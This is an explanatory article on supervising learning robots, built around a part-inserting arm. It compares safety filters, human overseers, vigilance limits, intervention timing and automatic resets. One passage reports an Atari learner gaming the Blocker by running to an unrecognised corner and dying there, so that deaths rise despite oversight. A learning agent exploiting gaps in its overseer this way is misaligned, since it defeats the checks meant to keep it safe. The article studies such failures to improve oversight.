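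For the arm, the constraint is u ≤ −a + αah/v, where u is the acceleration towards the zone. At 10 centimetres and 0.5 metres per second, h is 3.75 centimetres. With α = 5 per second, the limit is −1.25, so the filter brakes at 1.25 metres per second squared rather than 2. Half a metre from the zone at the same speed, the limit is +6.75, and the filter does not change the proposed acceleration. For a robot with several motors and constraints, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem, usually a quadratic program, at every control step.

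### What a perfect supervisor would do

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, define a perfect supervisor by two properties. From any state in which some policy can avoid violations for ever, its action always leads to another such state. And whenever the policy's own action would do that, the supervisor passes it unchanged. If f(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s, F(s, a) the supervisor's output and 𝓕 the set of states from which violations are avoidable, then for every s in 𝓕

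- f(s, F(s, a)) is in 𝓕
- F(s, a) = a whenever f(s, a) is in 𝓕

With the arm at 10 centimetres and 0.5 metres per second, as in the earlier example, a perfect supervisor would pass any proposal that brakes at 0.43 metres per second squared or harder, because the arm could still just stop after the next check. The barrier filter with α = 5 corrects a proposal to brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it restricts the policy more than it has to. The simplex rule with the exact formula for h is perfect in this example, although its response is abrupt, because the definition requires the replacement to be safe, not gentle.

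According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a learner trained under an ideal supervisor of this kind loses no final performance. Real supervisors fall short of this ideal because their models, sensors and safe sets are approximate.

### Learning what is dangerous

Without a good model of the machine, the supervisor can learn from experience which actions lead to trouble, as Saunders and colleagues' Atari blocker learned from a person's decisions.

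An influential version dates from 2020. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, in *Recovery RL*, trained a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the chance that an action will lead to a violation. The estimate satisfies

Q(s, a) = C(s) + (1 − C(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

C(s) is 1 if state s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ gives less weight to later violations. When Q for the proposed action exceeds a threshold ε, a recovery policy that was trained separately to reduce Q takes over.

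Discounting also limits how far ahead the supervisor can detect a violation. With γ = 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen in twenty steps scores only 0.12. If ε is 0.3, the recovery policy doesn't start until the violation is eleven steps away, which for the arm is 1.1 seconds. That may be enough time to brake but not to free a crooked part.

The critic also needs examples of violations before training begins. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a person can supply them gently, such as by tipping a glass over slowly so that it doesn't shatter. In their simulated block-lifting task, the method used 20,000 recorded steps and still did well with 1,000. They compared it with five earlier methods on six simulated tasks, and its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 80 times higher than the next best. On a real surgical robot that had to reach a target around a forbidden zone, the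 ratio was 12 times higher. Each comparison used three random seeds. The ratio can rise through more successes as well as fewer violations, so these results don't give a violation rate.

FAITH uses a critic that estimates how bad the worst violation will be. With g(s) as a measure of harm, positive when a constraint is broken, the critic approximates

Q(s, a) = max{g(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}

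An action is acceptable if Q plus a small margin is at most zero. A second network learns to make the smallest correction that makes an action acceptable, so the supervisor needs no optimisation while the robot moves. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that network with a search over 1,025 sampled actions, the supervisor ran 18 times slower and performed no better.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train several networks to predict a machine's next state and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the prediction is unreliable. The supervisor is trained only inside this learned model, where failures do no damage, and learns to avoid both failures and uncertain regions. The policy then explores under the supervisor's protection. The new data enlarge the region where the model is reliable, so a retrained supervisor can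 allow more.

| Design | What engineers must supply | Work at each control step | Typical way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a written safe set | A model, a formula for the set and a tested fallback | One prediction and one formula | The set is too small, so the supervisor intervenes needlessly |
| Simplex with a simulated fallback | A model and a tested fallback | A simulation of the whole recovery | The simulation leaves out an obstacle or ends too soon |
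| Barrier filter | A valid margin function and a model of how actions change it | An optimisation problem | The function ignores a motor limit, or no solution exists |
| Safety critic with recovery policy | Examples of violations | A few network evaluations | The critic misjudges states unlike its training data |

Every design also needs sensors that report the relevant state.

### Violation and intervention rates

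A supervisor can prevent every violation and still interrupt often. Thumm and colleagues tested theirs in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, for two million steps with each of ten random seeds. It prevented every violation in the tasks where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards.

They then trained a simulated six-jointed arm to reach targets near a moving person. Emergency stops interrupted 2.5 per cent of the policy's steps, or ten per 400-step episode, and up to 7.5 per cent early in training. The team then checked the whole of each proposed movement in advance and replaced those likely to trigger a stop, which cut the rate to about 0.25 per cent, or one interruption per episode. Thumm and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real arm, but these rates come from the simulation.

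Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep every part of its body out of protected areas. They ran 4,096 episodes for each method.

| Supervisor | Walking: episodes without violation | Walking: average return | Pushed: episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% |
| Barrier filter, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% |
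| Barrier filter, least cautious setting | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% |

A safety rate of 99.95 per cent means two violations in 4,096 episodes. In the walking task, FAITH matched the most cautious barrier filter on safety and kept 97 per cent of the unsupervised return. When the robot was pushed, FAITH's safety lead over that filter was less than one percentage point, about the size of the sampling error. Its return was lower because the robot gave up its balance to fall away from the protected area. Nearly 15 per cent of pushed episodes still ended in a violation. The team demonstrated the controller on a real humanoid but collected no failure statistics there, and they give no formal guarantee.

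Eisele and colleagues tested their method on a simulated cart that had to keep a pole balanced while moving to a goal near the edge of the permitted range. The learner failed at most once in each of ten random seeds. On this task and a simulated two-legged walker, their method had at most a hundredth as many failures as the methods they compared it with. Its performance on the walker stopped improving early, apparently because the region where the model was reliable grew too slowly.

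In Haroon and colleagues' study, the supervisor almost stopped intervening once training had finished. It overrode 0.04 per cent of the best cart-pole policy's decisions and none of those made by policies trained with another algorithm.

### How supervisors fail

**The supervisor's model is wrong.** Zhang and colleagues tested barrier filters on a braking problem much like the arm's, in which an object with limited acceleration must stay between two points. The filters used a model in which the object could change speed instantly. At a cautious setting, 99.95 per cent of episodes stayed safe, but at a looser one none did, because the filter braked too late. Caution can hide a modelling error until someone relaxes the setting to improve performance.

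Supervisors can tolerate some modelling error. When Haroon and colleagues changed the masses of their simulated machines by up to 30 per cent in either direction, performance declined gradually, and the supervisor intervened where the policy was no longer adequate. Their mathematical guarantee didn't cover the three-dimensional drone even with the correct mass, so the evidence for the supervisor's good results there is only experimental.

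An automatic supervisor can't respond to a hazard it misses. In Safety Gym, one obstacle can hide another from the robot's distance sensor. Making the supervisor allow for hidden obstacles would have restricted the robot more, so Thumm and colleagues gave the supervisor the exact position of every obstacle. A supervisor in a workshop wouldn't have all those positions. If someone puts a mug beside the socket, the arm's supervisor won't account for it unless a camera detects it.

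The same tests included buttons the robot was not allowed to touch. A permitted button could become forbidden while the robot stood on it, so stopping no longer guaranteed safety. The team left the buttons out of the supervisor's task, and the robot kept pressing wrong buttons.

A sensor may also fail during the emergency. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a fallback that uses only the measurements that remain reliable, and adjusts normal operation so that this fallback is always available. A flying vehicle, for example, can stay where it is still able to land, since it remains safe on the ground at zero speed without any control input. If the arm's wrist sensor fails, a fallback can't ease off until the force reads 5 newtons, but it can still lift the arm two centimetres using the joint sensors.

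When no safe action is left, a barrier filter's optimisation problem has no solution, so its designers must decide beforehand what the machine should do. If the arm is 5 centimetres from the forbidden zone and moving towards it at 0.5 metres per second, a violation is unavoidable, but full braking slows the arm to 0.22 metres per second by the time it enters, leaving it with a fifth of its kinetic energy. In such cases, FAITH's correction network moves towards the least harmful action. In the pushed episodes that every method failed, it reduced the average depth of intrusion by about 40 per cent compared with no supervisor.

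A simplex supervisor can be too cautious. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) points out that such a supervisor can permit only what its fallback's certified region covers. If engineers can prove only that the fallback works within 5 degrees of balance, the learner can't try 8 degrees, even if the fallback could recover from there. Jäger and colleagues let the supervisor choose among several fallbacks while the machine runs, which enlarges the region open to the main controller.

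Control can switch rapidly between the supervisor and the policy. After the arm brakes, its margin grows and the supervisor hands control back. The policy speeds up again, the margin shrinks, and the supervisor brakes. With ten checks a second, this can shake the arm and anything it holds. Jäger and colleagues also report rapid back-and-forth corrections in filters that solve an optimisation problem at each step. One remedy is to return control only after the margin has recovered well beyond the level that triggered the switch.

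Cao and colleagues replace the switch with a mixture:

action = (1 − λ) · policy's action + λ · fallback's action

λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

The margin m runs from 1, well inside the safe set, to 0 at its edge. The learner adjusts the parameter p. Halfway to the edge, the fallback has a weight of 38 per cent if p is 1 and 8 per cent if p is 5. At the edge, the fallback takes over completely. Random exploration shrinks with the policy's share of the action, so the machine explores less as it nears the edge.

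They compared this method with others on four simulated tasks. The table gives the average number of violations over five seeds.

| Method | Pole on a cart | Blood glucose control | Drone | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 74.4 | 24.4 | 2,437.2 | 1,895.6 |
| Barrier filter | 43.8 | 13.4 | 876.6 | 17,502.0 |
| Simplex switch | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0.2 |
| Gradual mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

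A valid barrier filter would have had no violations, so the violations in its row mostly reflect how hard it was to construct valid barriers for these machines. On the four-legged robot, the faulty filter did far worse than no supervisor. The simplex switch and the mixture used the same kind of fallback, so the drone's 50 violations suggest that its certified region wasn't quite accurate and that acting earlier made up for the error. Cao and colleagues also ran the mixture on a real cart and pole, 50 times a second over three runs. They acknowledge that the method still depends on a model, and that moving obstacles may require engineers to adapt the safe set.

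### A slow supervisor with broad knowledge

All these supervisors check a few quantities that someone chose in advance, and on the bench those don't include the part's angle. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, might detect the tilt.

In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of supervision with RoboHarness-Zero, a system in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra oversees a robot policy doing simulated kitchen tasks. The policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and it didn't learn during the tests. The supervisor normally checks progress every 8 seconds of simulated motion. If the robot stalls or goes for the wrong object, the supervisor usually rewords the instruction first. After two failed physical attempts at the same step, such as two missed grasps, it may briefly take over the arm and then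 return control to the policy.

The robot's policy succeeded in 115 of 200 scenes without the supervisor and in 141 with it. The supervisor turned 37 of the 85 failures into successes, but 11 of the 115 successes became failures. It had intervened in all 11 and taken over the arm in nine. In three cases a corrective grasp missed and the takeover program then held the gripper closed, so the robot couldn't try again. In another, the supervisor told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was apparently already using to stir corn.

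The interventions may not have caused these losses. The team also ran a version with no language model, which only repeated the original instruction every 8 seconds, and it failed in the same 11 scenes. Those may be scenes where the policy succeeds only by a narrow margin.

Whether such a supervisor helps depends on how good the policy already is. If the policy succeeds in a fraction b of episodes, and the supervisor preserves a fraction r of its successes and rescues a fraction s of its failures, the supervised success rate is

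b · r + (1 − b) · s

If the supervisor preserves the measured fraction of successes (r = 0.904) and rescues the measured fraction of failures (s = 0.435), a policy's success rate rises from 57.5 to 70.5 per cent. With the same fractions, a success rate of 95 per cent would fall to about 88 per cent. The fractions may not carry over to other policies, though. On four others, the supervisor preserved 58 of 59 successes and rescued only 18 of 141 failures.

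This supervisor is also slow. It made 71 requests to the language model in an average episode, and waiting for the answers took 87 per cent of the running time. A simulation can pause during the wait, but on the bench, an overseer that checks every 8 seconds can't enforce the force limit, though it could notice a crooked part between pushes. Shen and colleagues scored whether the robot completed its task, not whether it collided with something or pressed too hard, so the 37 rescues are evidence about task success rather than physical safety.

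## When should a person step in?

A person should step in when a danger takes seconds rather than fractions of a second to develop, and when recognising it requires knowledge that nobody has built into the supervisor. On the bench, an operator can notice a part that has slipped in the gripper or a mug that a colleague has left beside the socket, but she cannot react in time to a contact force that passes its limit in a few hundredths of a second.

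The main advantage of a human overseer is that nobody has to list the hazards in advance. Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophic action as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training, and left the overseer to recognise examples. She can also tell dangerous behaviour from merely poor behaviour, so she can let a learning car drive too slowly for weeks but step in before it hits a pedestrian. And she can dismiss a false alarm, such as a shadow across a keep-out zone.

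In return, she reacts slowly, her attention drifts, and somebody has to pay her for every hour of watching.

### Reaction and attention

*Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* cites average human reaction times of 250 milliseconds to something seen, 170 to a sound and 150 to a touch. These times cover only the delay before the person starts to move. The fast arm heading for the camera leaves 275 milliseconds, so an operator who reacts in 250 has 25 left to act.

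Any lag between the operator's button and the brakes leaves less time to stop the arm. In *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, people pressed a button to stop a robot arm before it crushed an egg, and the researchers added a constant 50-millisecond lag to represent the time a learning algorithm spends on its updates. With the same lag, the arm on the bench would enter the zone.

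A buzzer would save 80 milliseconds, but whatever sets off the buzzer has already detected the danger and could apply the brakes itself. These averages also overstate the operator's speed, because they describe someone who expects one signal and has one response ready.

The slow arm leaves the operator almost 4 seconds, so a quarter of a second hardly matters, but whether she is looking does. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research on this to Norman Mackworth, whose laboratory studies from 1948 onwards showed that people detect fewer brief targets the longer they watch. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. It starts sooner in harder tasks and is larger when signals are briefer. *Neurophysiological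 Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15 per cent drop in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

Suppose the arm's operator catches 90 violations in 100 when she is fresh, in line with the usual assumption of one failure in ten. If the 15 per cent fall is relative, she catches about 76 after half an hour, and her misses more than double. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from monitoring tasks in general, not robot supervision.

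Psychologists disagree about what declines during a long watch. An observer may lose sensitivity and find it harder to tell signals from non-signals, or she may adopt a stricter criterion and report only what she is sure of. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that much of the effect is a shift of criterion, driven by motivation and effort. Shorter watches are a training team's obvious remedy for lost sensitivity, but if the criterion has shifted, it might help to tell the operator that a needless hold costs a dollar and a missed violation costs two thousand.

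### Four and a half hours of Atari

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues ran the founding experiment on human blocking, which tested whether a person could protect a learner for a few hours and then hand the job to a program. Two of the researchers watched the learner play, with each game slowed so they could keep up.

At every step, the overseer saw the screen and the learner's proposed action. If the action was unacceptable, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the learner received a penalty instead of its reward; otherwise the action went through. The computer stored each screen and proposed action, with a label for whether the overseer had blocked it.

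After 4.5 hours the team paused the game and trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. The network scores each action, and the system blocks any action that scores above a threshold. The team's method was to start with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raise it until the learner could make progress. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

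Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined some. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird. With no oversight, a learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

When a human, and later an automatic Blocker, blocked their unsafe actions, the learners had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also worked on learners it had not been used with before, including one that the team had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

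Oversight worked less well in Road Runner, where dying at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, which is worth more points than playing on through the second. An early Blocker kept deaths rare at first. After 16 million frames, the learner found it could run along the very top of the screen, wait in the corner and let the coyote kill it there. The Blocker had apparently seen too few similar examples to recognise this, and deaths rose almost to the level of a learner with no oversight.

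The team then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. That is a large improvement for 20 minutes of work, but at the lower rate a run of 16 million frames would still include about 1,600 deaths.

The mislabelled frames may have come from ordinary lapses of attention, though the experiment didn't examine this. The errors did more damage as training data than they would have done during live blocking, where a lapse lets one violation through. A classifier trained on them can let the same violation through for as long as it is in use.

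### The price of a trained replacement

Saunders and colleagues estimated how long a person must watch before a classifier can take over:

C = t × ρ × N

The overseer's time is C = t × ρ × N, where t is the seconds she spends on each observation, ρ is the number of observations for every attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

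Collecting the examples took little time because the untrained learner kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Replacing the overseer gets harder as the learner improves, because these attempts become rarer. After about 200,000 frames, the learner had learned to avoid the zone and ρ had risen to around 100,000. With a learner that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

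The robot arm is closer to the case where human oversight takes many hours. It takes ten actions a second and attempts a violation in 1 per cent of its 300-step episodes, which is one attempt per 30,000 actions (ρ = 30,000). An operator watching in real time spends 0.1 seconds on each action. If the classifier needs 120 examples, as in Pong, she has to watch for 100 hours, but the whole training run lasts only 83. Contact hazards are probably more varied than one forbidden strip of screen, so 120 examples would probably be too few.

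The easiest quantity to change is ρ. Saunders and colleagues suggest seeking out catastrophes, for example by using a learner that explores aggressively or has practised causing them in simulation. On the bench, a technician could hand the arm crooked parts so that every episode includes an attempted violation. That would reduce ρ to 300 and the watching time to one hour. The risk, as in Road Runner, is that staged violations may not look like those the learner later finds.

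### Learners forget what is dangerous

A learner may still need oversight after it starts behaving well. Saunders and colleagues tested a learner that had human protection at the start and afterwards received only penalties, with no blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The learner's catastrophe rate fell but never settled at zero.

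To find out why, the team counted how often a protected Pong learner still attempted catastrophes under four conditions. Learning was either on or off, and the learner either chose actions at random according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one.

| | Random choice | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on | 0.012 attempts per episode | 0.079 |
| Learning off | 0.003 | 0 |

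Random action choices don't seem to have caused the violations, because taking the most probable action made matters worse while learning was on. The rate of catastrophic actions fell only when learning stopped, which points to catastrophic forgetting, where new updates to a neural network overwrite what it learned before. A learner that stays out of the forbidden zone stops collecting examples that teach it to avoid the zone. Even after the system had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and 0.3.

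While the arm is still learning, a week without violations is therefore weak evidence that it no longer needs protection. The operator can leave if something else blocks violations for the rest of the run. Freezing the policy would remove the cause this experiment identified, but the arm would stop learning.

### How people supervise robots

Saunders and Sastry knew which actions to block and watched every frame for them, but people who supervise robots today mostly respond to other cues. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with steering robots remotely, as each supervised a simulated arm learning three handling tasks. The team had also trained a strong reference policy for each task, which let them estimate how promising any state or action was.

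The robot's individual actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. What differed was its recent progress, which the team measured as

V(s now) − V(s k steps ago)

where V(s) is the estimated value of state s, higher when the goal is nearer. People tended to take over after this had stalled or turned negative. A simple rule built on it identified 61 per cent of takeovers in data the team had held back, though only 17.5 per cent of the moments it flagged were real takeovers. Guessing at random scored 8 per cent on both counts.

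The supervisors were asked to step in when the robot seemed to be failing or getting nowhere, so the result partly reflects their instructions. It still matters for safety, because a stall is a poor warning of danger. An arm jammed against the rim of a socket stalls because it is already pressing on it, so an operator who waits for the stall will step in after the force has peaked.

The operator's correction may not be very good either. In the same study, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. Measured in steps to the goal, corrective actions took on average 3.16 times as long as the best available ones, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations that people gave in advance. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal. The interface may be partly responsible, since participants steered with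 a small hand controller while looking at two camera views. If the aim is only to prevent a violation, pressing a button that holds the arm still is much easier than steering it.

Experience affects when people step in and how much they help. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. Everyone saw the same recording of the robot until they placed a single waypoint to redirect it. The team then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered.

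The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, and their help did not significantly increase the ground the robot covered compared with working alone. People with more experience gave the robot time to free itself, and their help did improve coverage. In one tunnel system, where the robot mostly coped, it did better without human help. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators' 6.8, while the people in between rated theirs at 4.2, so confidence is evidently a poor basis for choosing an operator.

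Only five participants were experienced, and the study scored exploration rather than danger. If a robot might break something, stepping in quickly, as the novices did, could be better, because a needless stop usually does much less harm than a late one.

### Stepping in late

Operators often see a problem developing and wait. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, list several reasons. A supervisor may be distracted, a small error may not show until it has built up, and as the policy improves she may trust it to recover. They model her as someone who adds up the robot's recent errors and acts when the total passes her tolerance:

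step in when c₁ + c₂ + … + c_w > α

Here c₁ to c_w are the costs of the last w actions, and α is the supervisor's tolerance, which is low when she is attentive and high when she is distracted and reacts only to critical errors.

Stepping in late is dangerous, and it also teaches the learner less useful behavior. If a person grabs the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the learner sees how to swerve away from trees but not how to stay on the road, so it will drift again and need more rescues. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with prompt, average or late corrections from a simulated expert, in equal amounts. Mean reward was 4,165 with prompt corrections, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with late ones. Runs ended early about three times as often with late corrections as with prompt ones.

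In their remedy, the supervisor afterwards grades how late she intervened, on a scale from 1 (the robot had made a minor mistake) to 4 (she was too late to prevent the crash). The method learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of driving that led to an intervention with stretches that didn't, and then trains the policy to keep that cost low.

In a simulated motorway task with human supervisors, 34 per cent of the resulting policy's drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85 per cent for a standard method that only imitates the corrections. The rates were 24 and 36 per cent at a roundabout, and 40 and 45 per cent at a junction. The method depends on honest grades from the supervisors. When the team replaced those grades with rough guesses, the motorway rate rose from 34 to 58 per cent.

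A policy that still fails in a third of its drives is far from safe. None of this helps when a supervisor takes control too late to avoid a crash, as some did during data collection.

### Calling a person only when needed

Because overseers' attention fades and their wages add up, researchers have looked for ways to reduce the time they spend watching. Saunders and colleagues proposed that the overseer could rest while the learner was far from danger or in familiar situations. But for any new kind of catastrophe, they required the system to either block the action itself or ensure that a person is watching.

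*ThriftyDAgger* (2021), from the University of California, Berkeley, is an early version of this idea. The robot hands control to a person when its situation is unlike its training data or looks likely to end badly, and a budget limits how often it may do so.

A gate of this kind will miss some dangers, but it may still reduce the total number missed. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of dangers, and an operator who has been doing something else catches 90 per cent of those flagged. Together they catch 85.5 per cent, which is less than the 90 per cent a fresh operator catches by watching everything, but more than the 76 per cent she catches after half an hour of watching. This comparison assumes that the arm backs off before it calls her.

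Once a robot can call for help, one person can supervise several. In *Genie Centurion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) built such a system for two-armed robots that made sandwiches and inserted connectors. A vision-language model checks whether the robot has completed each step of the task. If a step isn't complete within a set time, the robot pauses and waits for the operator, who can rewind it through up to three seconds of its recent movement and then show it what to do.

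In a test with two robots and one operator, the team measured how much of the robots' recorded time was useful and how much they spent waiting. Full use of both robots would score 2.0.

| Policy's success rate | Share of frames needing a person | Efficiency (maximum 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 47% | 1.86 |
| 60% | 39% | 1.90 |
| 80% | 27% | 1.92 |

The efficiency is impressive, but the middle column suggests how busy the operator was. If each of two robots needs her 47 per cent of the time, she is at the controls for about 94 per cent of the session and can hardly watch the other machine. If each needs her 27 per cent of the time, two robots occupy her for 54 per cent of the session and three for 81 per cent. Some psychologists blame the decline in attention on this kind of load. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes theories in which sustained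 tasks are stressful and gradually exhaust a person's mental resources.

Wang and colleagues chose not to detect failures, because failures take many forms that change during training, while success stays the same. This is sensible for collecting data but incomplete as a safeguard, because if a robot crushes something well before the time limit, nobody is called until the time runs out.

### Less labour, or less danger?

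Some recent systems replace the person's corrections as well as her watching. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, start from the observation that most human effort in robot training goes on attempts that aren't unsafe but are getting nowhere. Their program tracks an estimate V of how close the robot is to success, and computes a risk score

R = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

where ΔVᵢ is the change in V at the step i steps ago, ε the progress expected per step, and γ a factor below 1 that gives older steps less weight. When the score stays high, the program finds a similar past episode in which the robot got going again, and steers the arm towards the state it reached then.

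On five real tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, humans controlled 14.6 per cent of steps, down from 34.3 per cent with a leading method that relies on a human operator. Average success rose from 81 to 88 per cent. With 100 test episodes for each method, chance could explain the higher success rate, but hardly the drop in human control.

The formula is awkward for an arm that inserts parts, because V is high when a part is nearly in place, and a high V lowers the score for a stall. Suppose ε is 0.02, γ is 0.9 and V has been flat for three steps, so the sum is 0.054. The score is 0.033 if V is 0.4, but only 0.005 if V is 0.9. The designers wanted fewer interruptions near the finish, which makes sense for progress, but that is also when the arm is pressing hardest. A score like this cannot replace a force limit, and Deng and colleagues say that people remain important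 for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

In the follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a program learns during training when to leave the robot's policy in control and when to switch to one of two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other follows a scripted plan that can, for instance, reopen the gripper and retry a grasp. The averages below cover five tasks.

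| Method | Success rate | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Human corrections only (HIL-SERL) | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| Automatic recovery from one demonstration (AutoSERL) | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The human-only method had a human intervention rate of 34 per cent in the earlier study and 54 per cent in this one. The two studies used partly different tasks, so the percentages are comparable only within a study. The drop to 0.77 per cent is still large. Over half of all steps had some assistance, nearly all of it automatic.

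But these percentages count only the time a person spends controlling the robot, not the time she spends watching it. On the longest task, moving a ring, the person controlled the robot for 0.3 per cent of about 131 minutes, or roughly 24 seconds. According to Lin and colleagues, the remaining takeovers came mostly early in training, when the immature policy could enter unsafe states. Someone had to be present and alert to catch them. The program now handles the routine corrections that kept her occupied, so she is left watching for rare emergencies, which people are worst at detecting.

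For these systems, there is strong evidence about how much work people do at the controls, weaker evidence about how many hours they are present, and little evidence about danger. Deng, Lin and their colleagues measured success and human control but did not report the number of violations. Gao and colleagues warn that fewer interventions may cut costs, but that withholding necessary help undermines safety. A falling intervention rate could mean that the robot needs less help or that nobody is giving it, and the only way to tell which is to count violations separately.

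A cheaper arrangement, which Saunders and colleagues mention for some environments, doesn't require a person to react quickly. The system blocks any action that looks unfamiliar, and a person judges later whether it was safe. On the bench, the supervisor would back the arm off, hold it and send the operator a picture. In the illustrative run of 10,000 episodes, it makes 99 justified stops and 198 needless ones. If the operator needs a minute for each, she works for about five hours instead of 83, at a cost of roughly $200 instead of $3,320. The supervisor would still miss one violation in a hundred, and nobody would be watching when it happened.

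## When is it enough to reset and try again?

A reset is enough when the failed attempt has broken nothing, the machine can return to its starting state without help, and the next attempt has a fair chance of going better. Resetting is usually enough if a part has tilted, but it may not be if the part is wedged, and it never is if a pin has snapped.

### Rescue and clearing up

Engineers use resets in two ways. A rescue starts before the violation. For example, if the force at the wrist is 34 newtons and the policy proposes another push, the arm lifts off instead. Clearing up starts after the attempt has ended and puts the arm, the part and the socket back as they were. A rescue may have to work in less than a tenth of a second, while clearing up can take as long as the engineers will tolerate. A fallback controller only has to keep the arm within its constraints, but a reset also has to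 leave the bench ready for another attempt.

Neither kind of reset repairs damage. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot can do things it cannot undo, such as pushing an object off the table, burning out a motor, dropping an item where neither of its two arms can reach, scattering loose grains, or taping up a box before filling it. A person can pick up the object or open the box, but the motor needs replacing.

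A reset also fails if the arm comes back still holding the part crooked, so the routine has to put the part down and grip it again.

The reset motion can itself be dangerous. Pulling a wedged part upwards may take more than 40 newtons, so the force limit and the supervisor have to stay active while the arm resets. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran eight two-armed robot stations unattended and capped the force of the grippers so that a bad contact would cause a stall instead of breaking something.

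### Learning to undo the task

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies side by side. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy earns its reward by returning to the starting state. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The forward policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. The algorithm looks up Q_reset(s, a), the reset policy's expected future reward if that action goes ahead.
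3. If Q_reset(s, a) is below a threshold Q_min, the algorithm discards the action and hands control to the reset policy. This is an early abort.
4. Otherwise the action goes ahead, and the forward policy continues until it runs out of steps.
5. The reset policy then tries to get back to a starting state. If its last N attempts have all failed, the algorithm asks for a hard reset.

If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is roughly the probability that a reset will succeed. If the arm's abort threshold, Q_min, is 0.4 and the estimate for another push on the tilted part is 0.35, the arm lifts off without pushing. Early in training, the reset policy works only from states close to the start, so the arm aborts early. As the reset policy improves, the forward policy may go further from the start.

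In a small grid world with squares that the learner could not leave, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 per cent, and the learner needed no more steps to solve the task. In a simulated task of pushing a puck to a goal, the method reached the same final reward as standard training with half as many hard resets, but it learned more slowly. For a simulated cheetah running on a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many hard resets as standard training and earned substantially more reward, probably because the learner spent less time stuck after falling off. The comparison with standard training favours the method, because standard training did a hard reset after every attempt.

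If the threshold Q_min is too high, the algorithm aborts almost everything and the learner never gets far enough to find the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues used several value networks, whose estimates differ most in unfamiliar states. In the grid world, versions that aborted when the average or the lowest estimate fell below Q_min failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. Only the version that aborted when every estimate fell below Q_min explored efficiently. A much more cautious threshold worked in the puck task, where estimates ran from 0 to 100. With Q_min raised to 80, the learner earned nearly the same reward with a third fewer hard resets.

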